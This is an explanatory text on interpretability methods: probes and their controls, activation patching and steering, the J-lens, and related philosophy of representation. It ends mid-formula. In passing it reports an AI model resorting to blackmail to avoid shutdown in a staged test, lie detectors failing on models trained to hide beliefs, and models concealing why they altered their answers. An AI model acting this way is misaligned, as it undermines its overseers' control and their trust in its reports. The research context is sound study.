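The best known of the older safeguards is Hewitt and Liang's control task, which the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes as a baseline for probes. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus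 its accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe's high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, because that probe could memorise almost any labels.

High selectivity doesn't rule out the a + b problem. Suppose we give each of the hundred pairs of digits a random number as its label. A linear probe on h = (a, b) will do badly on this control task because it has only three numbers to adjust, but it will do perfectly on real addition. Its selectivity will be high even though the model hasn't added anything. The control task detects memorising, and the probe can add a and b without memorising.

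Random labels can also mislead in the other direction. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on a control task. That score made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. To explain the conflict, the paper questions the assumption that a model's activations cannot help with a random task.

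A good control has to preserve any shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would work when patched in elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where perfect ranking scores 1.

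Two further baselines are the input itself and an untrained network. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, used both with small transformers that they had trained to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The digit in position D, counting from zero on the right, is

y = ⌊N / B<sup>D</sup>⌋ mod B,

which means dividing N by B<sup>D</sup>, rounding down, and taking the remainder after division by B. In base 16, for example, the number 255 has the digits 15 and 15. The formula suggests two intermediate results, B<sup>D</sup> and N / B<sup>D</sup>. Linear probes read the first with an R² of 1.00 and the second with an R² of 0.96, where R² is the share of the variation that the probe explains. From the raw values of N, B and D, a linear formula reached only 0.25 and 0.50, so the networks had made both quantities much easier to read.

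But these quantities were also readable in untrained networks with the same design and random weights, in some cases nearly as well. For N / B<sup>D</sup>, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports a similar result for the language model Pythia-160M, where a classifier could read remainders from an untrained version with accuracy well above chance. So an intermediate result can be readable simply because a network mixes its inputs in many ways.

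### Looking for the wrong variable

Probes also fail when the researcher looks for a different variable from the one the model uses. Suppose a model reads conversations between Alice and Bob, one of whom owes the other money. One entry in its activation is +1 if the speaker is the debtor and −1 if the listener is. A researcher trains a probe to predict whether Alice owes Bob. If each of them speaks half the time and owes the money half the time, +1 means "yes" when Alice is speaking and "no" when Bob is. The probe will do no better than chance, even though the model tracks the debt perfectly.

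A linear probe would still fail if a second entry identified the speaker, because a weighted sum can correctly classify at most three of the four combinations of speaker and debtor. A more flexible probe would succeed, but it would also be better at memorising.

A probe can miss an intermediate result if researchers describe it in different terms from the ones the model uses. In a model that plays the board game Othello, the linear probes in *Emergent World Representations* (2022) did poorly at classifying pieces as black or white, but those in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) succeeded at classifying them as "mine" or "yours". Freeborn (2026) argues in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* that the variables neural networks learn often don't match the natural variables of their subject. If so, the problem may be common,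 and researchers should try several ways of describing an intermediate result before concluding that it is absent.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

A probe can pass a test on new cases and still track the wrong property. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using the activations they produced in Meta's LLaMA 30B. The training statements covered animals, cities, companies and other topics, but not scientific facts. When tested on scientific facts, a probe of the last layer was right 82.6% of the time, as we would expect if it had found a general representation of truth.

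They then tested it on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun." Accuracy fell to 40.8%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. A probe whose output was unaffected by the word "not" would have scored about 17%, because negation would have made each of its correct classifications wrong. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to 52.6%.

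The probe had apparently learned some property that coincides with truth in simple affirmative sentences. Levinstein and Herrmann list candidates such as "true and contains no negation" and "true and commonly believed". A model's rules can be ambiguous in the same way, since a model that seems to name a state's capital may be naming its largest city. Only cases where the two answers differ can show which one it gives. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, recommends running the same probe, without retraining, on deliberately changed inputs. If a red mug was the only target in training, a probe for the target's position may just give the position of the red mug.

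Levinstein and Herrmann also tried a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It gives the probe a sentence and its negation, and trains it to produce two probabilities, p<sup>+</sup> and p<sup>−</sup>, that make this penalty small:

(1 − p<sup>+</sup> − p<sup>−</sup>)² + min(p<sup>+</sup>, p<sup>−</sup>)².

The first term rewards probabilities that add up to 1, and the second rewards confidence. But a probe that assigns 1 to every affirmative sentence and 0 to every negated one has no penalty, and it is right only half the time if half the affirmative sentences are true. The actual probe came close to this at the last layer, where it averaged 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones, and its accuracy was 55.2%.

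Negation is now less of an obstacle. *Truth is universal* presents a classifier that addresses this failure and separates simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. But detectors can still be unreliable on new kinds of cases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested lie detectors on 31 models prompted to lie, and the detectors worked better on more capable models. However, the detectors that used activations did much worse on 13 models that the researchers had trained to hold hidden beliefs.

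### Reading back what the model has just written

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a probe applied afterwards may only recover the written words. If a model has just written "Dallas is in Texas", we would expect its activations to represent Texas, so finding Texas there is not evidence of what the model had worked out before writing the sentence.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, ran into this problem when they had Qwen3-8B decide whether an assistant should interrupt a group conversation for one of five reasons, such as correcting a factual error. After the model had written its reasoning, probes for the reason agreed more with the reason it had written than with the correct one. This agreement was largely absent before the model began to write, so it may not mean that the model was honestly reporting its internal reason.

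They also probed for the decision itself, scoring the probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen "interrupt" case above a randomly chosen "stay silent" case. Guessing gives 0.5. Before the reasoning, the probe scored 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a classifier given only the words of the conversation. After the reasoning, it scored 0.976. Mendi and Bent take the rise as a sign that the model forms its decision while it reasons. They may be right, but their text-only classifier was not given the written reasoning, so some of the rise could come from words there that revealed the decision. A fairer comparison would give the classifier that text too.

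### Harding's three conditions

Even a probe that avoids all these problems shows only part of what we want to know. Jacqueline Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three conditions for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform its task.
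- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern can, at least in principle, represent the property wrongly.

A successful probe establishes Information, and its average loss (the standard measure of error in its probabilities) gives a minimum for how much information there is. If all fifty states are equally likely, identifying one takes log<sub>2</sub> 50, or about 5.64 bits. A probe with an average loss of 1 bit therefore shows that the activations carry at least 4.64 bits about the state. They may carry more, since a better probe could have a lower loss.

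No probe can establish Use. A probe that reads the Texas switch gets the same score on machine A, which uses the switch to produce "Austin", as on machine B, which doesn't. Levinstein and Herrmann give another example. A man's uncle is always wrong about whether stocks will rise or fall, so the man forecasts well by reversing whatever his uncle tells him. The uncle's advice carries accurate information, but the uncle doesn't believe the accurate forecasts or use them when he buys stocks.

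To test for Use, Harding proposes removing the information about a property from the activation while leaving other information roughly as it was. The output should then get worse in the way we would expect. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If it uses information about whether the subject is singular, removing that information should bring the two words closer to 50% each. A switch from "is" to "was" would not count as evidence, because both verbs are singular.

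Showing that a model misrepresents something also requires an intervention. In Harding's example, the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If a probe on BERT's activation also outputs "verb", the mistake could be in BERT or in the probe. To find out which, we can change the activation so that it represents a noun and check whether BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical.

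*Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects the third condition, arguing that a mostly inaccurate representation can still produce reliable success at a particular task. It also objects that Harding's account is less general because it ties representation to one task at a time. Tying representation to a task is an advantage for claims about a reasoning step, because a model might use its representation of Texas to name the governor but not to name the capital.

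Darade and Thorat's transformers show that a model can have Information without Use. A probe could read the quotient N / B<sup>D</sup> from the activations at the token for D. Darade and Thorat replaced what the answer positions received from this token with what they would have received from it in a different prompt. Every answer stayed the same when the other prompt had a different N or B, but 99.84% of the answers changed to the other prompt's answer when it had a different D. The answer positions were therefore getting D from that token, not the quotient.

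## Testing whether the answer depends on the intermediate result

Darade and Thorat's replacement test was an intervention. Researchers can intervene on a language model in several ways because they can overwrite any activation while the model processes a prompt.

### Removing, replacing and adding

Suppose *h* is the activation at one layer and token while a model answers the question about Dallas, and *u* is a vector of length 1 whose direction represents Texas. The dot product *u* · *h* measures how strongly the activation represents Texas. Researchers can change this value in three ways.

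*Removal*, or ablation, deletes the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (u · h)u.

*Replacement*, or patching, needs a second run of the model on another prompt, such as the same question about Oakland. Researchers save the activation *g* from that run and copy it into the Dallas run, either whole (h′ = g) or only along one direction:

h′ = h + (u · g − u · h)u.

*Addition*, or steering, pushes the activation along a direction by an amount α that the researchers choose:

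h′ = h + αu.

The later layers then process the altered activation as usual. The weights stay the same, unlike in methods that edit a model's stored facts.

The usual measure of an effect starts from logits, the scores a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities. Let D be the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Austin". Suppose D is −5 in the Dallas run, +5 in the Oakland run, and +3 in the Dallas run after a patch. The size of the effect is

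(D<sub>patched</sub> − D<sub>Dallas</sub>) / (D<sub>Oakland</sub> − D<sub>Dallas</sub>) = (3 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.8,

where 0 means that the patch changed nothing and 1 means that it moved the model all the way to the other answer. A removal has no second run to compare with, so researchers often report the share of the original lead that it destroys. If "Austin" led by 5 before the removal and by 1 afterwards, the loss is (5 − 1) / 5, or 80%.

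Removing a state helps show whether it is necessary for the answer, and adding it helps show whether it is sufficient to produce one, in both cases given the rest of the network. Necessity alone doesn't show that a state implements a step. Machine C couldn't print anything without its Texas switch, but it didn't need the switch to choose the city.

Replacing the representation gives evidence about both sufficiency and necessity. If the Dallas run now gives "Sacramento", the California representation was sufficient to select the city while the rest of the run still came from Dallas. If the run still gives "Austin", the Texas representation was not necessary. Replacement also tests a more specific prediction than removal. Removal could damage the model and lead to any wrong answer, but if the model uses the state to find its capital, replacing Texas with California should produce "Sacramento".

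### Flipping a disc in the Othello model

The Othello model from the previous test suits this one because the rules of the game determine exactly what should change. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it encloses a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the enclosed discs then change sides. *Emergent World Representations* introduced a small transformer that learned the game from lists of moves, without seeing a board or the rules. According to *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026), it was trained on 20 million games of random legal play, so it learned which moves are legal, not which are good.

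Probes can read the position of every disc from this model's activations. Beckmann and Queloz compare this to finding that a listener who calls out legal moves has laid out two sorts of seeds in a grid that matches the board. The obvious next step is to replace one seed with the other sort and see whether the calls change. For the model, that means editing the activations that represent a disc and checking whether the predicted moves change.

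Suppose it is our turn, we have a disc on A4, the opponent has one on B4, and C4 is empty. Playing C4 is legal because it encloses B4. Researchers then push the activation along the probe's direction for B4, from "yours" to "mine". If no other line makes C4 legal, a model that uses its internal board should stop predicting C4, even though the moves it has read still make C4 legal. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, found that simple edits of this kind made the model predict only moves legal on the edited board, with almost no errors, so the model's predictions depend on its internal board.

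This result doesn't show how the model works out the board. The model seems to have many local rules, each covering a few squares, rather than the rule book's single rule for enclosing discs, which covers every line on the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron (a single unit in a multi-layer perceptron) that follows the rule "if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's." Nobody has ruled out that the model also has a more general procedure.

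Singh and colleagues looked for similar rules in the neurons that turn the board into legal moves. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activity from a few yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. To check that these neurons matter, they chose a pattern of discs that makes a square legal and removed the neurons whose trees respond to that pattern. They then compared positions where this pattern made the square legal with positions where a different pattern did.

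Outside the central sixteen squares, the removal lowered the square's logit by 1.85 in the first kind of position and by 0.68 in the second. The move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases of the first kind and 0.76% of the second. This tenfold difference suggests that the neurons do what their trees describe. But the move kept more than 1% of its probability in over 90% of cases, so Singh and colleagues conclude that the model has other ways of predicting it.

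Even when the board can be read from the model's internal representation, some predictions may not depend on it. Cao and colleagues recount a finding by Vafa and colleagues that a version of the model trained on real championship games would predict a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to the same board. If its predictions depended only on the board, they would have been the same after both openings.

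### The Jacobian lens

Researchers can train a probe for each of Othello's 64 squares, but they cannot easily train one for every concept a language model might use. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for a model's whole vocabulary at once (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic, July 2026).

Their method is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a tiny change to each number in one list would change each number in another. For each layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how changes to the activation at one token would affect the final layer at that token and later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts:

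J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final, t′</sub> / ∂h<sub>ℓ, t</sub>, over prompts, tokens t and tokens t′ ≥ t.

Multiplying this table by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. Pushing the activation along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" now or later. Researchers read an activation by scoring it against every direction and listing the highest-scoring words.

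*J-Space* (2026), an article on the Hugging Face website, shows such a reading for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. At the last word of the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", "spiders" topped the list in layers 22 to 24, and from layer 25 the list shifted to body parts such as "legs" and "claws".

The lens is built from causal effects, but these are average effects of very small changes. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) therefore analyses it as a first-order approximation. The lens lists words that the activation would tend to make the model say across many contexts, but the model may not be using them in this one.

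Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 25 of the directions are strongly active at a time. They define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these directions. The J-space part of an activation accounts for less than a tenth of its variation.

### What swapping changed

To test whether the model uses what the lens shows, Gurnee and colleagues swapped two words. They measured how much of each word's direction the activation contains, exchanged the two amounts and left everything else alone. If an activation contains 6 units of "spider" and 1 unit of "ant", it contains 1 unit of "spider" and 6 of "ant" after the swap. The general formula is

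h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where the columns of V are the two directions, c holds the two amounts, and σ exchanges them.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". When researchers replaced its internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", it answered "6". In a couplet whose first line ends in "night", replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" changed the ending from "the coming fight" to "the morning light", so the edit also affected the word before the rhyme. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a representation that only accompanies the reasoning to a scoreboard, since changing the numbers on it does not change the game.

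Across 50 two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the new intermediate result in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These rates are high, because the edit has to produce one particular answer. In the other trials, the model may have reached its answer another way, or the lens may have found the wrong direction.

The swap might work by changing the answer directly. If the "spider" direction overlaps with the direction for "8", and "ant" with "6", swapping the animals also swaps some of the answer. Gurnee and colleagues therefore compared swaps of the intermediate result with swaps of the answer, starting at different layers. If swapping the intermediate result worked only because of this overlap, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, the swap of the intermediate result took effect a median of about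 17% earlier.

Another experiment tested how much of what a probe can read affects the model's answer. For 90 two-step questions, the researchers found a direction for each intermediate result without the lens, by averaging activations from other prompts that implied it. They split this direction into its J-space part, which carried roughly 10–15% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space at its original values so that later layers couldn't copy the change into it. Most of the intermediate result's representation in these activations therefore seems to have little influence on the answer.

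They also made the same swap in prompts that asked for different facts. After the swap from "France" to "China", the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across the countries, months, animals and number words they tried, 76 of 192 swaps produced the predicted answer, and doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Swaps mostly failed where the original word had been only weakly active, as number words were.

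### What survived removal

Gurnee and colleagues then removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token, across a band of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, so that the removal would affect its reasoning more than its choice of words.

With the widest band, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. It did about as well as before at classifying the sentiment of a text, answering multiple-choice questions, judging whether sentences were grammatical and finding answers in a passage. Its summaries, translations, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Its performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when it could write out its working than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the written steps replaced the internal ones.

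Removing ten directions at every token shows that answering two-step questions requires something in the J-space, but only the swaps show that the answer depends on "spider" in particular.

### One fact and two routes

A state can implement a step in one task and only accompany another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish that never named the language, followed by questions, and replaced the model's internal representation of "Spanish" with that of "French" at the question's tokens. When they asked what language the passage was in, the model answered French. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, its answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It also still detected when a French sentence interrupted the Spanish.

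The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens at similar rates in all these tasks, so a probe would have found no difference between them. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answer on essentially every trial where the model had to name the language or infer something from it, and had almost no effect on the other two tasks. *J-Space* interprets this as evidence that the model processes the same fact by two routes, one for routine language processing and one for reporting and flexible reasoning.

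However, the swap did not change the passage itself, so the model could have continued in Spanish by drawing on the passage's Spanish words. The two routes might therefore begin at different tokens rather than at two separate representations of the language. A second experiment avoids this problem by changing every token. The model can break lines of text at a regular width, which requires tracking how many characters a line contains. In one example, the researchers changed every count in the forties to one in the sixties. When they asked for the length of a line, the answer changed from 46 to 65, and when they asked for the first letter of that number, it changed from F to S. The model's own line breaks did not move.

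But when the model was only breaking lines, no counts appeared in the lens, so the swap had almost nothing to change. Together, the experiments show that line-breaking and continuing in Spanish don't depend on the J-space, but they don't show what these abilities depend on instead.

### Commentary, replication and criticism

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, most brain processes run separately and without awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that many processes can draw from. Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has a similar function, but take no position on whether models have experiences.

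Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, wrote one of the responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research, but also list differences from the brain, such as the absence of recurrent loops that sustain activity. They do not think the paper has fully demonstrated the sudden, all-or-none entry into the workspace that their theory predicts.

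In one experiment, a model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, which implies France without naming it. It was then told either to name the implied country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" direction in later layers made the model less likely to say "France" under either instruction. Removing it in earlier layers barely affected the model's answers when it was told to name the implied country, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it was told to name a different one. A claim that a model uses its representation of France should therefore specify the layer as well as the task.

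Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, and two colleagues tried to replicate the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. Nanda reports that they succeeded on a multilingual task and one involving typing errors, and saw a weak positive effect when the model had to report what it was thinking of. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks could be because they made mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is weaker than the original model.

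On two-step questions, swapping the intermediate result changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself worked better at every depth. Qwen therefore lacked the pattern that, in Claude, had shown that the intermediate swap wasn't just inserting the answer. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that pairs such as France and Paris have related directions. A model could then combine a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris, without first identifying France. Nanda still finds the evidence from Claude convincing, but the experiment doesn't settle whether Qwen uses an intermediate step.

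*J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens predicted the next token less well than a simpler method in two small, old models. Its writer, a self-described beginner, did not test intermediate results or intervene on anything, so the finding has little bearing on the claims in dispute.

### How interventions mislead

An intervention can put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. Suppose one number in an activation is always between 6 and 8, whatever the city, and later layers rely on that range. Setting the number to 0 will ruin the answer even though it contains no information about Texas, while setting it to its average of 7 will do little. So researchers often replace a state with its average or with its value from another real run, and compare the effect with the effect of an equally large change in a random direction. A patch from another run can still create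 an unnatural combination, since a Dallas run with a California state contains traces of both places.

A patch can also activate a pathway that the model was not using. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes this problem. For example, suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 for Texan cities and −1 for Californian ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for every city, but if it became negative, later layers would favour "Sacramento". The model gets its actual answer by a separate route.

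The activation is (1, 0) for Dallas and (−1, 0) for Oakland. Replacing the whole Dallas activation with Oakland's has no effect, because the second number is still 0. Now suppose a researcher patches only along the diagonal direction u = (1, 1)/√2. Then u · h = 1/√2 and u · g = −1/√2, and the formula for replacement gives

h′ = (1, 0) − √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1).

The second number is now negative, and the model answers "Sacramento". The researcher has combined a number the model ignores with a pathway that is normally inactive, which makes it look as if they have found the direction that represents the state.

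Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion in that paper is too broad because it also covers explanations researchers would want to accept. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute does not change the arithmetic, and a simple check is to compare the effect of patching one direction with the effect of replacing the whole activation. If patching the direction has the larger effect, that effect may come from a silent pathway.

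Backup components cause the opposite error, making a state look unused when the model does use it. Suppose one component adds 4 to the lead of "Austin", while a second adds nothing as long as the first is working but adds 3.5 when it stops. Removing the first lowers the lead by only 0.5, even though the whole lead had come from that component. Wang and colleagues found backups of this kind in GPT-2 small in 2022, in *Interpretability in the Wild*. A removal that has no effect is therefore weak evidence that a state only accompanies the answer. Replacement is often a better test, because the first component stays active and the second may stay inactive.

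Finally, a direction can steer the output even if the model doesn't normally use it to produce that output. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the J-space. They asked whether the J-space represents who does what to whom, which a monitor would need to distinguish "the model plans to deceive the user" from "the user plans to deceive the model".

Suppose a model reads either that a doctor treated a nurse or that a nurse treated a doctor, and then has to say who did the treating. Its score for "the doctor" is +3 in the first case and −3 in the second, a gap of 6. A push that only raises the score for the word "doctor" might change the scores to +5 and −1, leaving the gap at 6. A push that changes which role the model gives the doctor should mainly affect the second case, so the scores might become +3.2 and +1, reducing the gap to 2.2.

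In two of the three models that Dawlah and colleagues tested, pushing along a direction for the role changed what the model reported, but the gap changed no more than it did under control pushes. Probes read the roles almost perfectly from the full activation, but they did worse on its J-space part than on a random part of the same size. Removing the J-space specifically damaged role tracking in only one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT. In the other two, the model's own record of who did what seems to be outside the J-space.

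Interventions on longer answers are especially prone to this problem. In a staged test, Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and it never resorts to blackmail. After researchers removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it sometimes did, which Anthropic takes as a sign that its good behaviour may have depended partly on recognising the test. Nanda points out that the removal also makes the model less likely to write those words, and anything it writes affects what it does next. He expects that part of the effect is real, but the experiment can't show how much.

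### Replacing the steps that a model writes out

The same tests apply to reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, since written steps can also merely accompany the answer.

For *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (March 2026), Hao, Chen and colleagues inserted sentences into the reasoning of three models, which then continued as if they had written the sentences themselves. For example, when the request was to list the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the inserted text said to avoid Einstein and gave either a mild reason or a hostile one, hatred of humans. Across 50 such requests, the models normally included the expected item more than 99% of the time. With the hostile reason inserted, this fell to 26% for DeepSeek-R1 and to about 8% for Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B. When Hao and colleagues asked the models why the item was missing, their answers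 mentioned the hostile reason in only 5%, 18% and 1% of cases respectively.

Written reasoning can therefore control an answer, and a model's later explanation is unreliable evidence of whether it did. But the inserted text was an explicit instruction to leave something out, so the experiment does not measure how often models use the steps they write on their own.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, tested whether a model's final answer depends on the intermediate results it writes down. They gave two small Qwen3 models lists of made-up facts of the form "The r of X is Y", and questions that required chaining two to six of them. The models wrote down each intermediate result. For each step, the researchers changed one fact so that the step had a different result, then ran the model again. They copied the activations for the new result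 into the original run, at the tokens where the model had written the old one. If the final answer depended on that step, it should change to the answer that the remaining facts gave for the new result.

In Qwen3-4B, patching layer 8 of 36 changed the answer to the predicted one for 76.9% of steps. Patching the same activations into a random position did so for 11.3%. Changing the fact itself in the prompt's activations succeeded in 83% of cases, so patching the written steps worked nearly as often as this method could be expected to.

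Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also tried the simpler method of editing the written word and letting the model continue, which gave the predicted answer for 88.2% of steps. They conclude that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its written steps, because the model may just be rereading the changed text. The patch could equally understate this reliance. Editing a word changes the activations in every layer at that position, whereas the patch left lower layers unchanged, so later tokens could still get the original result from those layers. The true figure may be between the two.

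The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied on its written steps less as the chains grew longer. Patching a step gave the predicted answer in 68.4% of cases for chains of two facts but only 29.7% for chains of six, even though the researchers used only runs where the model followed the required format and answered correctly. Damage from the patch may explain some of these failures. In others, the model may have worked out its answer from the facts in the prompt instead of using the correct step it had written.

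## Testing whether one internal state serves every case of the rule

An intervention on the question about Dallas is evidence only about that question. The model might reach "Austin" through its Texas state when the city is Dallas, but have memorised the answer for Houston. To claim that the model follows a rule, we need evidence that the same Texas state helps produce the answer for every Texan city. Davies calls such a state a causal common factor.

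### Davies's three conditions

In 1990, Davies asked whether neural networks could have tacit knowledge of rules and mostly concluded that they could not. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Céline Budding (2025) sets out the three conditions he used and argues that language models can meet a version of them.

- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- *Causal systematicity*: where several input-output pairs share a pattern in their meaning, one mechanism inside the system helps to produce all of them.
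- *Syntactic structure*: inputs that share this meaning also share a physical property, which determines which mechanism processes them. "Syntactic" has nothing to do with grammar here.

Budding's example is a small network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin". If the network is causally systematic, every sentence about the Eiffel Tower goes through one mechanism and every sentence about the Brandenburg Gate through another. Syntactic structure requires something at the input, such as a particular unit, that is active whenever the sentence is about the Eiffel Tower. Language models easily meet the condition of semantic description, because their inputs and outputs are words, so the dispute is about causal systematicity and syntactic structure.

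### Coffee in different contexts

In an ordinary computer program, the symbol for coffee is the same string of bits wherever it occurs, so a procedure can respond to that string. The networks Davies had in mind represent coffee by a pattern of activity across many units. This pattern varies with context, for example between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", and the different coffee patterns may have no part common to all of them.

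Davies argued that without a shared property, nothing ensures that the same mechanism processes all of these inputs. The network then lacks syntactic structure and therefore causal systematicity. Saying that it has tacit knowledge of a theory with a single axiom for "coffee" is at best approximately correct.

The philosopher Jürgen Schröder objected in 1998 that this criterion puts distributed networks in the same class as lookup tables, because neither has a single mechanism for all the coffee inputs. Yet the two seem very different. A network that has learned about cups of coffee may respond sensibly to a mug of coffee because the two patterns are similar, while a table without an entry for mugs has no response at all. Schröder proposed changing the definition of causal systematicity to distinguish networks from tables. He also suggested that an implicit rule could be psychologically real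 without being causally efficacious. Even if he is right, a claim that a model implements a step still requires causal efficacy, because it is a claim about what produces the answer.

### Whether nearness is enough

Budding replies to Davies that the shared property need not be identical in every case. It is enough if the network produces similar activation patterns for inputs with similar meanings and then processes those patterns in similar ways. She credits this to the embedding layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers.

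The later layers are a better place to answer Davies than the embedding layer. A GPT model's first activation for a token depends only on the token and its position in the text, so "coffee" initially makes the same contribution in every phrase, and Davies's strict condition already holds. Context changes the activation only in later layers. Those are the layers that matter for Texas, because the word isn't in the question and the model has to construct its Texas state from "Dallas" in one prompt and from "Houston" in another.

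In those layers, patterns don't have to be close together to be processed the same way, and being close doesn't guarantee that they will be. Suppose the patterns for coffee in three contexts are (5, 3), (6, 2) and (3, 5), and a pattern for tea is (4, 2). The tea pattern is 1.4 units from the first coffee pattern, while the third coffee pattern is 2.8 units from it. If the next mechanism responded to everything within a certain distance of (5, 3), it couldn't respond to the third coffee pattern without also responding to tea. But the two numbers add up to 8 in every coffee pattern and to 6 in the tea pattern, so a mechanism that responds when the sum is above 7 will treat all the coffee patterns alike and not respond to tea.

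Appealing to the sum is a better reply to Davies than appealing to nearness. The sum is a physical property of the pattern and determines what happens next, so the network meets his strict condition even though no single unit has the same value in all three contexts. In a real network the sums might be 7.9, 8.0 and 8.2, but the mechanism would still respond to all of them.

However, such a shared quantity is too easy to find after the fact. If we have one activation of 4,000 numbers for each of 200 cities, and no activation is a linear combination of the others, some weighted sum of those numbers equals 8 for all 200, even if the cities have nothing in common. As with a probe, we therefore have to test the quantity on new cities and then intervene on it.

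### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Budding takes her evidence from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, in which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) changed facts in language models by editing their weights. They first looked for the activations that matter most when a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the numbers representing the subject, and then restored one activation at a time. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Multi-layer perceptrons contributed much more than attention at that token.

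They then edited one of these perceptrons with a method called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats a weight matrix W as a memory that turns a *key*, a list of numbers identifying the subject, into a *value*, a list carrying information about it. The key varies with the words before the subject, as Davies would have predicted, so Meng and colleagues averaged it over 50 short random texts. Call this average k<sub>*</sub>. They searched for a value v<sub>*</sub> that made the model give the new answer, and changed the matrix so that k<sub>*</sub> would produce it:

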